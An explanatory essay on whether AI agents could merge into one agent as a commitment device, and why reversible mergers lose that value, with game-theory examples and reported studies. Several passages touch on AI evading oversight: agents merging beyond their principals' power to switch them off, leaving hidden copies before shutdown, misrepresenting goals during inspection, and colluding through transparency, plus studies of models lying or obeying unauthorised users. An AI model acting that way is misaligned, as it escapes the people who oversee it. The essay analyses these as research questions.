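# Why reversible mergers of AI agents lose their value as commitment devices

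## How AI agents could merge, and why merging would bind them

A merger of AI agents is a proposed arrangement in which several agents hand their resources and decisions to one agent, which then pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Such an agent usually acts for a principal, which may be a person, a company or some other body. Two agents with different principals can often see a deal that would benefit both, but fail to make it because neither can rely on the other to keep its side. A merger would avoid this problem by combining the two agents into one, so that neither remains as a separate party who could break the deal.

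The members of a merger are the original agents and the principals behind them, since either could later want to leave. Everyone else is an outsider, including rivals that bargain or compete with the merged agent. Both members and outsiders have to judge how likely the merger is to last. A member that expects the others to leave will hold something back, and a rival that expects the merged agent to split up has less reason to reach an agreement with it.

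### Deals that fail for want of a promise

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty between states. War is costly, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops two rational governments from settling before they fight. One answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. States may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement, and they may also have incentives to renege on it. Powell (2006) separates these two parts of the problem, and a remedy can address either one.

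Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both would therefore prefer a deal to leave each other alone over fighting, but without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because a cheat loses future business, but they don't help here, since the first betrayal kills the victim.

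Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is x. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, p₂ its chance if B attacks first, and c the cost of war to each side. A keeps the peace only if x is at least p₁ − c, and B only if x is at most p₂ + c. No peaceful division will hold, then, if the advantage of striking first, p₁ − p₂, exceeds the combined costs, 2c. For example, if the two chances are 0.7 and 0.3 and the cost is 0.1, A needs at least 0.6, but B will let it have at most 0.4. Yet each side would get 0.5 from an even split and only 0.4 from a war in which both attack at once with even odds.

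At the even split, A could gain 0.1 by attacking first. This is A's temptation, the extra amount a party would get by breaking a promise instead of keeping it, before any penalty.

Fearon's commitment problems arise even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly, as the two in this example do. By analogy, very intelligent AI agents would not escape the problem just by reasoning well, because each would see that the other had an incentive to cheat. Fearon also analysed a state whose power is growing. To keep its rival from attacking now, the state would promise to keep its later demands modest. But once it is stronger, it will want to demand more. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still can. AI agents whose capabilities improved at different speeds could face a similar problem.

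### Commitment and credibility

A commitment is a step that removes a future option or attaches a penalty to it, taken to change what others expect and do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its standard form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes a class of bargaining tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than that. Even a price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

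Schelling noticed a weak point in this device, which is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has some reason to refuse. Schelling also pointed out that a threat is less believable when the threatened party can see a loophole in it. The same should hold for promises, and an open permission to leave is a highly visible loophole.

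Bargainers use commitments to extract concessions from each other, but a promise is a commitment too, and Schelling thought one necessary whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat. His example is a company's "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Some promises are very hard to make binding. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who would gladly swear silence in return, but they may find no way to enforce the oath. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling mentions ancient enemies who addressed such problems by exchanging hostages, drinking wine from the same glass and marrying their sons and daughters to each other.

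For a promise to work, the agent making it must be bound by it, and the other party must know that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. An agent could bind itself completely and still gain nothing if nobody else could verify that it had.

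### Trading or merging

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about future AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began by comparing AI agents to companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when employees and managers have different interests from the owners. A merged company still has to monitor its employees and managers.

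Dai suggested that the balance would be different for AIs. Two of them could build a third AI and give it a goal that combines their own. In the simplest version, each original has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The new AI maximises a weighted average:

U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that the parties set by bargaining. They check during construction that the new AI will pursue this goal, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

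Suppose two agents can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Acting separately, each agent gains 1 by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 1. A merged agent that gives the two equal weight controls both moves and chooses the highest average. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one cheats, and 1 if both cheat, so the merged agent cooperates.

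Dai's claim about cost depends on when the checking happens. Trading partners have to police each other for as long as they trade, while the builders of a joint AI inspect it once. Dai thought this inspection would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, since an existing AI might display one program and run another. In symbols Dai did not use, suppose that policing a trade costs m in every period and that the parties discount each later period by a further factor of d. The present value of the policing costs is then m / (1 − d). With m = 1 and d = 0.95, this is 20, so a merger is cheaper if the single inspection costs less than 20.

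Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily, step by step, into a singleton, one agent in charge of everything. Minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same benefit by all adopting a common utility function, as long as somebody could verify and enforce the change. Dai had a trusted third party in mind for this, but saw that the process could stall when only two blocs remained, because there would be no third party left.

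The weighted average is a simplification. Dai proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals, but a fixed average is inefficient when those beliefs differ from the start. An efficient merged agent would judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and would give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predicted events better. A party that predicted badly would gradually lose influence and could well regret the deal.

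### Secure joint construction

In the message, Dai did not explain how the handover would work. A later version of the proposal uses a procedure called secure joint construction, which builds on Tim Freeman's idea for how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. In Freeman's scheme, the AI that has to prove its program agrees to be replaced. Both AIs watch a manufacturing process build a new machine that runs the stated program. The old AI then shuts down, and the new one takes over everything it had.

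The only change needed to make this a merger is that both original agents shut down and hand over their resources. They first exchange proposals until they agree on a joint program. They then build a machine to run it, with each agent monitoring the work, and transfer their resources to it.

Whoever transfers first might hand over everything and get nothing back. The parties can remove this risk by programming the new machine to handle a failed transfer. If B fails to transfer, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred.

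Game theory describes fairly exactly what such a machine could enforce. Suppose two players each submit a joint plan, which may include lotteries, and a fallback strategy for themselves. If the plans match, the machine carries them out; if not, it carries out each player's fallback. A plan is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its submission alone. This is possible if and only if the plan gives each player at least its security level, the most that player could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the invented case above the security level is 1, so mutual cooperation, at 3 each, meets the condition. So does a coin toss between mutual cooperation and a round in which only A cheats, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B 1.5. The machine can therefore enforce a very unequal deal as firmly as a fair one. It replaces the court that would enforce a contract, but the parties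 still have to bargain over the terms.

### What does the binding

This procedure turns an agreement into a commitment because the original agents give up their resources and stop acting separately. The inspection makes the commitment credible by letting each party see what it is handing its resources to.

If the originals shut down but their principals keep the assets, each principal could fund a new agent, and the old rivalry would resume. If the assets are transferred but an original keeps running, it might still hold passwords, contacts or knowledge that it could use against the merged agent. This second problem is hard to rule out with software, because a program may have left a copy of itself somewhere before it shut down in front of witnesses, whereas a person who signs a contract has only one body, which courts can find.

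Merging is harder for agents that act for principals, a case Dai's message did not consider because the AIs in it appear to own what they transfer. An agent that acts for a company controls the company's money only as long as the company lets it. Chan and colleagues, writing about much simpler arrangements, point out that a user can defeat some of them by shutting the agent down. A merger of agents with principals would bind only if the principals also gave up their power to withdraw funds, revoke access or switch the machine off. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning they let people stop or correct them. A corrigible agent can hardly merge with one that is not, or that answers to different people, unless somebody gives up some of that control.

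Suppose the members complete the whole procedure but include a right to secede, which lets any member leave with a share of the resources without the others' consent. They can still learn from the inspection what the merged agent will do while it lasts, but not how long it will last, because that now depends on what each member later wants. Members would have reason to watch one another for signs of departure and to keep reserves in case someone left. These precautions would be a recurring cost, whereas Dai's advantage came from a one-time cost. If they cost 0.6 per period in the earlier example, they add 12 to the total cost of merging, and the merger beats trading only if the inspection costs less than 8.

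### Doubts about merging

Some critics doubt that AI agents would have utility functions to average. Neural networks are not written around an explicit utility function, and whatever goals they have may be spread through the network in a form that nobody can read. Defenders of merging reply that the agents don't need an explicit function. If the agents could isolate the part of each network that ranks outcomes, they could train a successor on a weighted average of the two outputs, though they would still have to examine the networks to set fair weights. Defenders also argue that AIs with separable goals would merge more easily and so outcompete the rest, but this assumes that such AIs would be nearly as capable as the others, which is far from obvious.

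Verification is the more serious obstacle, since the whole saving depends on it. Agents that watch a machine being built can establish which network it runs, but if nobody can interpret the network, they will still be far from knowing what it will do. Bargaining also gives agents a reason to misstate their goals. An agent that claims it would be furious with a small share may get a bigger one, and it might even find it worthwhile to rebuild itself so that the claim is true by the time the other side inspects it. The other side could consult records of how the agent was trained, or both could open their internals to each other under a protocol they trusted. Whether detection would keep ahead of deception between equally able agents is an open question. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that reading each other's code can in theory help agents trust each other, but that this had not yet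 found practical uses.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that matching values would be enough, because many other things affect coordination and agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. The reply is that conflicts of interest cause most of the waste in large organisations, through shirking, the cost of catching shirkers, and internal politics. A shared goal would remove these, although it would do nothing about delay, error or the difficulty of dividing up complicated work. Hanson's point mainly concerns how large the gains from a merger would be, since a merged agent that coordinates badly could still be one that no member can leave.

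Another objection is that maximising a weighted average of two agents' utilities can give everything to one of them. Suppose each agent cares only about how much cake it gets and values every slice equally. The merged agent would give all the cake to whichever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it would be indifferent to who gets the cake, and a tiny change could send it all to one agent. The two could toss a coin for priority, but the loser would then badly want to back out. Defenders answer that most goals have diminishing returns, so maximising an average produces a real division. Even in the cake case, they say, the merged agent could serve whichever party took fewer resources to serve, and each party, not yet knowing which that would be, would expect to gain.

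These answers work best for parties who can foresee the choices the merged agent will face. Parties who cannot may prefer a procedure that leaves each of them some continuing power, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. Democracies accept a good deal of inefficiency from divided power for much the same reason. But keeping power conflicts with the commitment, because a member can later use that power to leave the merger.

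### Where things stand

At the end of 2026, merging in this sense is still a proposal. The nearest practical work concerns commitment devices for agents that stay separate. These are narrower, because each covers one bargain at a time, while a merger would cover everything its members do. Chan and colleagues list escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until both sides have performed, and assurance contracts, in which pledges take effect only if enough others pledge as well, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. They expect the quickest progress from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transfer once set conditions hold. One agent can publish such a contract and another can verify it without trusting whoever wrote it. But many agreements depend on facts outside the blockchain, such as the condition of a building, and a smart contract cannot apply to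 them without a reliable digital source for those facts.

Chan and colleagues outline open research questions on the subject, including when the law should enforce commitments between agents. They also warn that agents may cooperate in ways that harm people outside the coalition. An agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to a project the user does not support.

Hammond and colleagues regard commitment as dual-use because the power to make believable promises tends to come with the power to make believable threats, which helps extortionists. Parties may also rush to commit before the others do and end up with commitments that cannot all be met. As a historical warning, they cite Perimeter, the Soviet system often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated and left little chance of stopping it once triggered. They recommend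 keeping people in the loop where the stakes are high, but recognise that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no person can intervene. They also suggest research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change.

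## Who can undo a merger, and whose trust depends on it

Members can undo a merger in three ways. A right to secede lets any one member leave alone. Dissolution by consent ends the merger only when every member agrees. In a forceful exit, a member breaks the rules by leaving and faces whatever consequences follow. For example, the member's principal might seize the computers that run the merged agent. No agreement can make forceful exit impossible, but safeguards can deter it.

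A merger involves two kinds of promises. The members promise each other to pool their resources and share the gains as agreed. The merged agent makes promises to outsiders, such as to leave a rival alone or not to settle a dispute for less than a certain amount. Different parties rely on each kind, so a way to undo the merger that is harmless to one kind can ruin the other.

### A dispute over 100 units

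Suppose A and B have merged into an agent, AB, which disputes 100 units of a resource with a rival, C. AB has committed to demanding 60. If the two sides fail to agree, they fight, and each side ends up with 30. A and B split whatever AB gets equally.

If nothing can release AB from its demand, C has to choose between accepting 40 and fighting for 30. It accepts 40, and A and B get 30 each.

Now suppose A and B can dissolve the merger whenever both agree, and C insists on 60 for itself. AB's commitment obliges it to fight, which would leave A and B with 30 between them, while conceding would give them 40. They can therefore gain 10 together by dissolving AB, building a replacement without that commitment, and taking C's offer. C can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to accept 40, and A and B end up with 20 each.

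Neither A nor B has broken a promise to the other. Each had a veto, and each chose to concede because 20 is better than the 15 it would have got by fighting. Dissolving AB by consent therefore leaves the promises between members intact but destroys the commitment towards C. A promise to leave C alone would be just as weak, because if A and B ever stood to gain by attacking C, they could dissolve AB and build an agent that had promised nothing.

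The example assumes that C can stand firm. If C could back down too, the outcome would be uncertain, because C would also rather have 40 than fight, and each side would wait for the other to give way. AB would still have lost its advantage, which was that C had to decide knowing that AB could not retreat.

### Buying out one member

If members can secede, C needs to win over only one of them. The result depends on how well a member can do alone. Suppose a single member facing C can get only 10. A gets 30 by staying, so C must offer it slightly more, say 31. Once A leaves, B settles for 10, and C keeps 59. Compared with AB staying together, C gains 19, A gains 1 and B loses 20.

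C could offer up to 50 for A, because that would leave C with 40, the same as if it had accepted AB's demand. B might also offer A up to 50 to stay, since AB expects to win 60 units and B would have only 10 if A left. If B matches every bid up to that limit, the merger survives and C still gets 40, but A now takes 50 and B takes 10. In that case, the right to secede has ruined the bargain between A and B even though A stays.

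C may also be able to buy off the members for much less. Suppose it offers 12 to any member that leaves. If A expects B to stay, A refuses, because staying brings 30. If A expects B to leave, A accepts, because 12 is better than being left alone with 10. B reasons the same way, so both staying and both leaving are stable outcomes. If both leave, C pays 24 in total and keeps 76. C has to pay less when the members trust each other less.

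| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out, and C accepts AB's demand | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Dissolution by consent, and C holds firm | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Right to secede, and C buys out A for 31 | 31 | 10 | 59 |
| Right to secede, and B pays A 50 to stay | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Right to secede, and both members take 12 | 12 | 12 | 76 |

A right to secede also allows everything that mutual consent allows, since two members who both want to drop AB's demand can both leave. It therefore endangers both kinds of promise, even without counting a member's temptation to leave when no outsider is involved.

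Members who can leave by force also threaten both kinds of promise, but only when they would gain more from leaving than it costs them to force their way out. C will pay at most 50 for A, and A gets 30 by staying, so C cannot buy A out if leaving by force would cost A more than 20. That cost also caps any penalty for leaving, since a member facing a larger penalty would leave by force instead.

### Delegation and renegotiation

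A and B are much like owners who hand decisions to a manager. Economists have long asked whether such a handover can convince a rival that the owners are bound. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper by Kalai and colleagues, credits Schelling with the idea that a player who delegates to an agent with irreversible instructions turns that agent into a commitment device. For instance, if an owner pays a manager partly according to sales, the manager will produce more than the owner would have chosen to, and a rival that knows this may cut its own production.

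This works most simply if the rival can see the contract. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that in the simplest case, contracts that outsiders cannot observe cannot serve as commitments. If C cannot see AB's instructions, changing them will not change what C does, so A and B might as well give AB whatever instructions serve them best given C's behaviour. C expects this, and the outcome is one that could have arisen without any delegation.

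Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that an owner adds only to motivate a manager or to share risk can also commit the manager, even though no outsider has read them.

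A visible contract still has a weakness if the parties can rewrite it. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, contrast contracts with capital investment. A firm that has built an oversized factory is stuck with it for some time, whereas the parties to a contract can cancel it as soon as both would benefit. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that tries to keep a competitor out by signing a contract with its workers, for example one that commits the firm to high output if the competitor enters. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers can share the gain from cutting output. If both have the same information, they will do so, and a competitor that foresees this will not be deterred.

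*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows the same problem in a small bargaining game. One player makes either a low offer or a generous one. The other gets 1 from accepting the low offer, nothing from refusing it, and 3 from accepting the generous one. The second player wants a reputation for refusing low offers, so it signs a contract with a neutral third party that sets a penalty of more than 1 for accepting one. If the contract is visible and fixed, the first player makes the generous offer. But if the contract covers both players' moves and its parties can renegotiate it, the first player makes the low offer, because the second player and the third party can then cancel the penalty and share the 1 unit gained by accepting. That unit corresponds to the 10 that A and B gain by conceding to C in the earlier example.

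A commitment keeps some of its value if something obstructs renegotiation. In Dewatripont's model, the obstacle is private information. When the firm or the workers know something the other side does not, a proposal to cut output may look like an attempt to exploit that knowledge. The two sides may then fail to agree on a cut, in which case the competitor will still face high output.

In Gerratana and Koçkesen's game, a third party cannot see what the first player offered. When the second player asks it for release from the penalty, the third party may believe that the offer was generous and refuse, so the threat to reject a low offer remains credible. In another of their examples, however, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, hiding the first player's move from the third party preserves no commitment value.

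In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) considered two principals whose agents play against each other. The principals announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret, and the agents have private information. Whether the announcements have any effect depends on whether a tougher move by one agent makes the other want to be tougher too, and on how an agent's actions directly affect the opposing principal's welfare.

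A contract can also remain a credible commitment if the parties cannot compensate each other. Gerratana and Koçkesen credit this case to earlier work by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo. Suppose conceding to C would give A 10 and B 30, while fighting would give each of them 15. A will agree to dissolve AB only if B pays it at least 5. If B cannot pay, A will veto the dissolution, and AB's demand for 60 will stay credible.

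By analogy, these exceptions probably help AI mergers less than they help firms. Agents merge partly to pool what they know and to divide gains efficiently. A merger that did both well would remove the obstacles to renegotiation that can keep a renegotiable contract credible.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models delegation to programs that can read each other, which is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs the programs together. One possible program compares its own text with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

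With the earlier payoffs for cooperating or cheating, two copies of this program cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the comparison fails, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can support the same range of deals as a jointly constructed machine, although here the players remain separate.

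Comparing texts is fragile, because a trivial difference in wording would cause both programs to defect. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can find a proof, no longer than a set limit, that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

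Duclaux and colleagues also examined programs that get only partial information about each other. If a program gets no information about its opponent, its owner is effectively choosing an ordinary action in the original game, much as Katz found for contracts hidden from outsiders. In the team's prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to last. They regard this effect as a danger when the agents are supposed to check each other on behalf of people.

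This assumes that the program a player inspects is the one that will run. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list modification after inspection among the problems facing such schemes. A player that could replace its program after the other had read it could switch to one that always defects and earn 4 instead of 3. The other player would expect this, and cooperation would collapse. AB's demand for 60 is in effect a program that C has inspected, and a right to dissolve AB lets A and B replace that program afterwards.

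In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that played each other for ten rounds at a time. Each program was a commitment for only those ten rounds, because the models could then study the opposing code and rewrite their own before the next ten. The best model correctly judged in 88% of cases whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent, so reading code was not the main difficulty.

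Hardware can help an outsider check that the code they inspected is the code that runs. Some processors allow this check for code running in protected areas, although Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on these areas. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses this kind of verification in a system for binding AI agents. The agent works inside a sandbox that both parties check before signing. The sandbox blocks each action unless the agent first supplies a valid mathematical proof that the action respects the contract.

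In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The sandbox holds a payment of €300 and releases it when the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place. It refunds the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. Neither side can change this outcome on its say-so alone. But the design protects the people who sign a contract, and C has signed nothing. To rely on a similar system, C would need to verify that it did not let A and B jointly end AB's commitment.

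### Partial commitments and the cost of being stuck

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, relaxed several of Tennenholtz's assumptions in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In the model, two agents interact before and after a time T, the first moment when both know which single program the other has committed to. After T, they report their demands and fallback policies. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each follows its fallback policy.

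Before T, an agent can bind itself in stages. It might rule out accepting less than half and decide the rest later, or delegate its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing new abilities. In Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, the players choose whole programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, but does assume that all their commitments are fully credible, which leaves aside whether A and B could later release AB.

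Fully credible commitments can also lead to conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. With the figures used for AB and C, they would then fight and get 30 each, wasting 40 units. The power to dissolve AB would let A and B avoid this, but it would also make their demand less believable.

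One proposed answer is a renegotiation program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) define in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player submits a default program and a rule for improving on the default outcome. If both rules pick the same mutually beneficial improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. The two sides might agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. Unlike dissolution by A and B alone, this kind of release also requires C's program to agree.

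Whether C has reason to accept AB's demand still depends on the terms of the improvement. Suppose that AB and C both demand 60 and renegotiation then splits the 100 units evenly. C would get 50 by clashing with AB but only 40 by accepting its demand, so C would have no reason to accept. If renegotiation instead raises each side only from 30 to 40, C gains nothing by clashing, and both sides are still better off than if they had fought. The version by DiGiovanni and colleagues likewise leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. Agents might still make higher demands because they expect a clash to do less harm. DiGiovanni therefore expects others to take part only if doing so does not encourage such demands.

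### Who may release an agent's promise

When several people share an ordinary AI assistant, a modest version of the same question already arises: who can release the assistant from a promise? Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whom assistants allow to do this. They started from a rule in the philosophy of promising that gives this power to the creditor, the person to whom the promise is owed. The creditor can let someone else decide, and the operator's policy can authorise others, but seniority alone gives nobody this power.

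In each episode, an assistant in a simulated workplace chat promised a team member, the creditor, that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when an agenda was final. The creditor, a colleague the creditor had named, another colleague, the creditor's manager or a bot might later try to cancel the promise, either directly or through a hint or a second-hand report. Wei and colleagues crossed fifteen situations with two policies, two time gaps, eight types of promise and three wordings to make 1,440 episodes. They ran six models and reported results on 1,080 episodes, after using the rest to tune the test.

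Without a written policy on who could cancel, the models sometimes kept promises that had been validly cancelled and sometimes dropped promises because someone without authority told them to. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, carried out the promised action in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then lost track of it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never made this mistake, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague directly told it to. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped it in 83%. The rates for dropped promises include some plain forgetting, since the models also dropped between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

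Most models also revived a promise that the creditor had cancelled when a colleague then told them to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol obeyed in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy stating who could cancel a promise largely stopped the two larger models from obeying people who had no right to cancel, but the smaller models still tended to act on cancelled promises. To address this, Wei and colleagues let five of the models keep a ledger of their promises. The ledger cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting on promises cancelled by the creditor or a named colleague from 67% to 6%. Without the policy, though, the models often recorded unauthorized cancellations. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% under the policy alone.

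The error rates come from scripted chats about small favours, in which the assistants were free to break their word, so they are weak evidence about a merged agent built to be bound. The creditor rule carries over more readily. A and B may release each other from their mutual promises, but only C may release AB from a promise made to C. If AB has promised to leave C alone, giving C a veto over dissolution would protect that promise, because C would refuse to release AB from it. The veto would not protect AB's demand for 60, because C would gladly release AB from that.

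## Why a free right to leave brings defection back

A member may want to leave a merger even if no rival is trying to buy it out. It may have learned enough from its partners to do better alone, or it may see a chance to take more than its agreed share. Suppose it has a free right to leave, which is a right to secede with no penalty and no notice period. The argument that such a right defeats the purpose of merging runs as follows:

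1. A merger gains something because its members refrain from competing with each other, or because they pool resources that they would otherwise keep.
2. At some point, a member can do better by leaving before the others than by staying.
3. A free right to leave allows it to do so.
4. The other members can foresee this.
5. They therefore hold resources back, spend money on guarding themselves, or leave first, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

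Suppose A and B have merged, and each earns 130 per period if both stay. If one leaves first, it earns 150, because it takes what it has learned with it and the other is slow to react. The member left behind earns 80. If both leave, each earns 95.

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A 130, B 130 | A 80, B 150 |
| A leaves | A 150, B 80 | A 95, B 95 |

A earns 20 more by leaving if B stays, and 15 more by leaving if B leaves, so A does better by leaving whatever B does. The same is true of B. Both leave and earn 95, although both would rather have 130. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two agents in the earlier cooperate-or-cheat example faced before they merged.

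An irrevocable merger solves this dilemma the same way it solved the earlier one, by putting a single agent in charge of both moves. The merged agent stays whole because that brings a total of 260, compared with 230 if one member breaks away and 190 if both do. A and B only have to decide whether to merge, and each gets 130 by merging instead of 95.

In the terms of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an irrevocable merger is a "hard" commitment device, while a penalty is a "soft" one. A merger with a free right to leave is neither, because an agent can leave in order to defect and faces no penalty for leaving.

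### Testing the premises

A free right to leave would do little harm in a merger whose benefits don't come from restraint or pooling. If two agents merged only to use the same data format, for example, neither would profit from abandoning a format that the other still used. But those agents could manage with an ordinary agreement. The agents with most reason to merge are those that can't rely on each other to keep a bargain, because cheating would benefit them.

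It is less obvious that leaving first pays, because the 150 in the example depends on a head start. If A's departure immediately put both members back where they started, A would fall from 130 to 95 and have no reason to leave. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) proves a general result of this kind. The players in the model, such as countries linking their carbon markets, form and end binding agreements, which can contain other agreements. Everyone covered by a new agreement has to sign it. In one version of the model, any member can later end the agreement, which also ends every larger agreement built on it.

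Even so, once the players reach an agreement that covers everyone, it lasts, no matter how much they care about the future. In the proof, a player who ends this agreement either restores the situation just before it or creates one that the same player could already have created from that earlier situation. A player who preferred either of these would not have signed.

So permission to end a merger is not enough by itself to break it. But Heitzig leaves out the case in which one member withdraws while the rest stay bound to each other, which a right to secede allows. The member that leaves could keep profiting from the others' continued restraint. Heitzig notes that older models of climate treaties, in which countries may leave freely and only one coalition can form, predict that stable coalitions will be small.

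The payoffs in Heitzig's model are also fixed, so a player who was content to sign has no new reason to leave later. An AI agent that became more capable inside a merger might well have one, like the rising state Fearon described. And the result covers only agreements the players have already reached. If each player can end an agreement alone, and they divide the gains period by period, it is still an open question whether very patient players will always reach a full agreement.

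Heitzig observes that software agents can always stop complying with an agreement, and that holding them to it requires enforcement from outside the negotiation, such as a court or a contract backed by collateral. A right to leave therefore adds little for agents that have only signed an agreement. In a merger by secure joint construction, however, the original agents shut down and hand over their assets, so they can no longer leave on their own. To give them a right to leave, the builders would have to program the merged agent to restore a member and return its share on request.

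In the example, each member does better by leaving whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's choice. Prediction matters more if the 150 is changed to 125, because each member would then rather stay as long as the other does. If A thinks B will leave with probability q, staying is worth 130 − 50q to A and leaving is worth 125 − 30q, so A leaves if q is more than 1/4. B reasons the same way. A merger can therefore break up because its members suspect each other, even if none of them would gain by leaving while the others stay.

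Members that fail to foresee an exit won't take precautions, and they will lose more when it comes. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. The players announced their orders before choosing. A lone Llama-4-Maverick agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

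Precautions reduce the gain from a merger but don't always eliminate it. Suppose A and B each spend 15 per period on safeguards that make it unprofitable to leave first. Each then earns 115, which is 20 more than it would earn alone. The right to leave therefore reduces each agent's gain from merging from 35 to 20.

The members could also pool less. If they pool half as much, and every gain and loss from the merger also halves, each earns 112.5 when both stay. A member left behind gets 87.5 instead of 80. But a member that leaves first gets 122.5, so the dilemma remains on a smaller scale.

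### Repeated dealings

The most serious objection to the argument is that members of a merger deal with each other again and again, and repetition can sustain cooperation without any binding. Suppose that the first exit ends the merger for good, so that both members earn 95 in every later period. Let d again be the discount factor. Staying forever is worth 130 / (1 − d). Leaving first is worth 150 now and 95 in every period after that, or 150 + 95d / (1 − d). Staying is at least as good if

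d ≥ (150 − 130) / (150 − 95) = 20/55,

which is about 0.36. A member that values the next period even 40% as much as the present one would stay. With these figures, then, a free right to leave need not bring defection back.

Other figures give very different results. A member might gain 400 at once by seizing shared hardware, earn 120 per period with a new partner, or divert resources for ten periods before the other member noticed.

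| What a member gets by leaving or cheating first | Smallest d at which it stays loyal |
|---|---|
| 150 once, then 95 | 0.36 |
| 150 once, then 120 with a new partner | 0.67 |
| 400 once, then 95 | 0.89 |
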